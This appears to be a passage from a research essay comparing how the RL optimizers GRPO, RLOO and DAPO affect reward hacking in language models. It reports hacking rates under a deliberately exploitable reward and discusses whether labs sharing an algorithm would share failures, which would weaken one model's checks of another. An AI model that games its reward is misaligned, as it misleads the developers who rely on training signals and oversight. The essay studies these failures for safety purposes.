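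The formulas support part of that explanation. If one rollout in eight uses the rewarded phrase, its advantage is +2.65 under GRPO and +6 under RLOO. If four use it, each has an advantage of +1 under GRPO and +3.43 under RLOO. RLOO's updates may therefore be larger, although AdamW cancels much of a constant difference in scale. But DAPO normally uses the same normalization as GRPO, and reward hacking was about as common with DAPO as with RLOO at 2B, so normalization can't be the only cause.

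The ranking may also reflect how fast each method learns. The reward goes only to the hack, so a model that learns faster also hacks sooner. At 2B, RLOO reached a high reward first, DAPO second and GRPO last. With more steps, GRPO might have reached the same level of hacking. Comparing the models at equal training reward would show whether GRPO resists hacking or only learns more slowly.

In the same study, the reward and model size also had large effects on hacking. With a less extreme reward that scored only the form of the response and favored refusals, the 2B model hacked 42.6% of the time. Adding a check for keywords from a reference answer reduced this to 25.5%, while keeping the form-only reward but using a 32B model reduced it to 18.3%. The gap of about 22 points between optimizers at 8B is comparable to these effects and larger than the gaps in most accuracy comparisons. However,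 that gap was measured with a reward designed to encourage hacking as much as possible, so it may not carry over to ordinary training.

No published experiment seems to have changed only the optimizer and measured the effect on deception, sabotage or resistance to oversight. Experiments on reward hacking and confidence are not a substitute, because a model can exploit a bad reward without deceiving anyone and can be overconfident without intending to mislead.

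### Would laboratories that share an algorithm share failures?

This gap matters when people rely on one laboratory's model to check another's. The check is useful only if the two models tend to fail on different cases. If a shared algorithm gave both models the same weakness, switching suppliers or adding a second model would protect them less than expected.

Two models can have the same accuracy whether or not they share weaknesses. Suppose each is wrong on 30% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of cases, and the second model is right on 70% of the cases the first gets wrong. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both are wrong on 30%, and the second is right on none of them.

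The existing evidence suggests two ways that models from different laboratories could come to share failures. One is through the algorithm itself. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a group, which favors overconfident forecasts whatever model it trains, so laboratories that use it with the same kind of reward should see the same problem. Developers can predict such a failure from the formula and remove its cause.

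Other failures probably depend more on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, PPO and GRPO amplified the same format when they started from the same model, but changing the pretraining mixture or model size could change which format was amplified. If training amplifies bad habits in the same way, two laboratories could end up with similar failures after using different optimizers on the same open model, and with different failures after using GRPO on very different base models. This is only a reasonable guess, because formats are much simpler than deception or sabotage.

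To test it, researchers could train several base models with several optimizers, using the same reward and a few seeds for each combination. They would then compare which cases the models fail, matching models of similar accuracy. If failures overlap more between models trained with the same optimizer than between those trained with different ones, the algorithm is a source of shared risk. With three base models, three optimizers and three seeds, this would take 27 training runs, which is affordable for small models but expensive for models as large as those that laboratories release.
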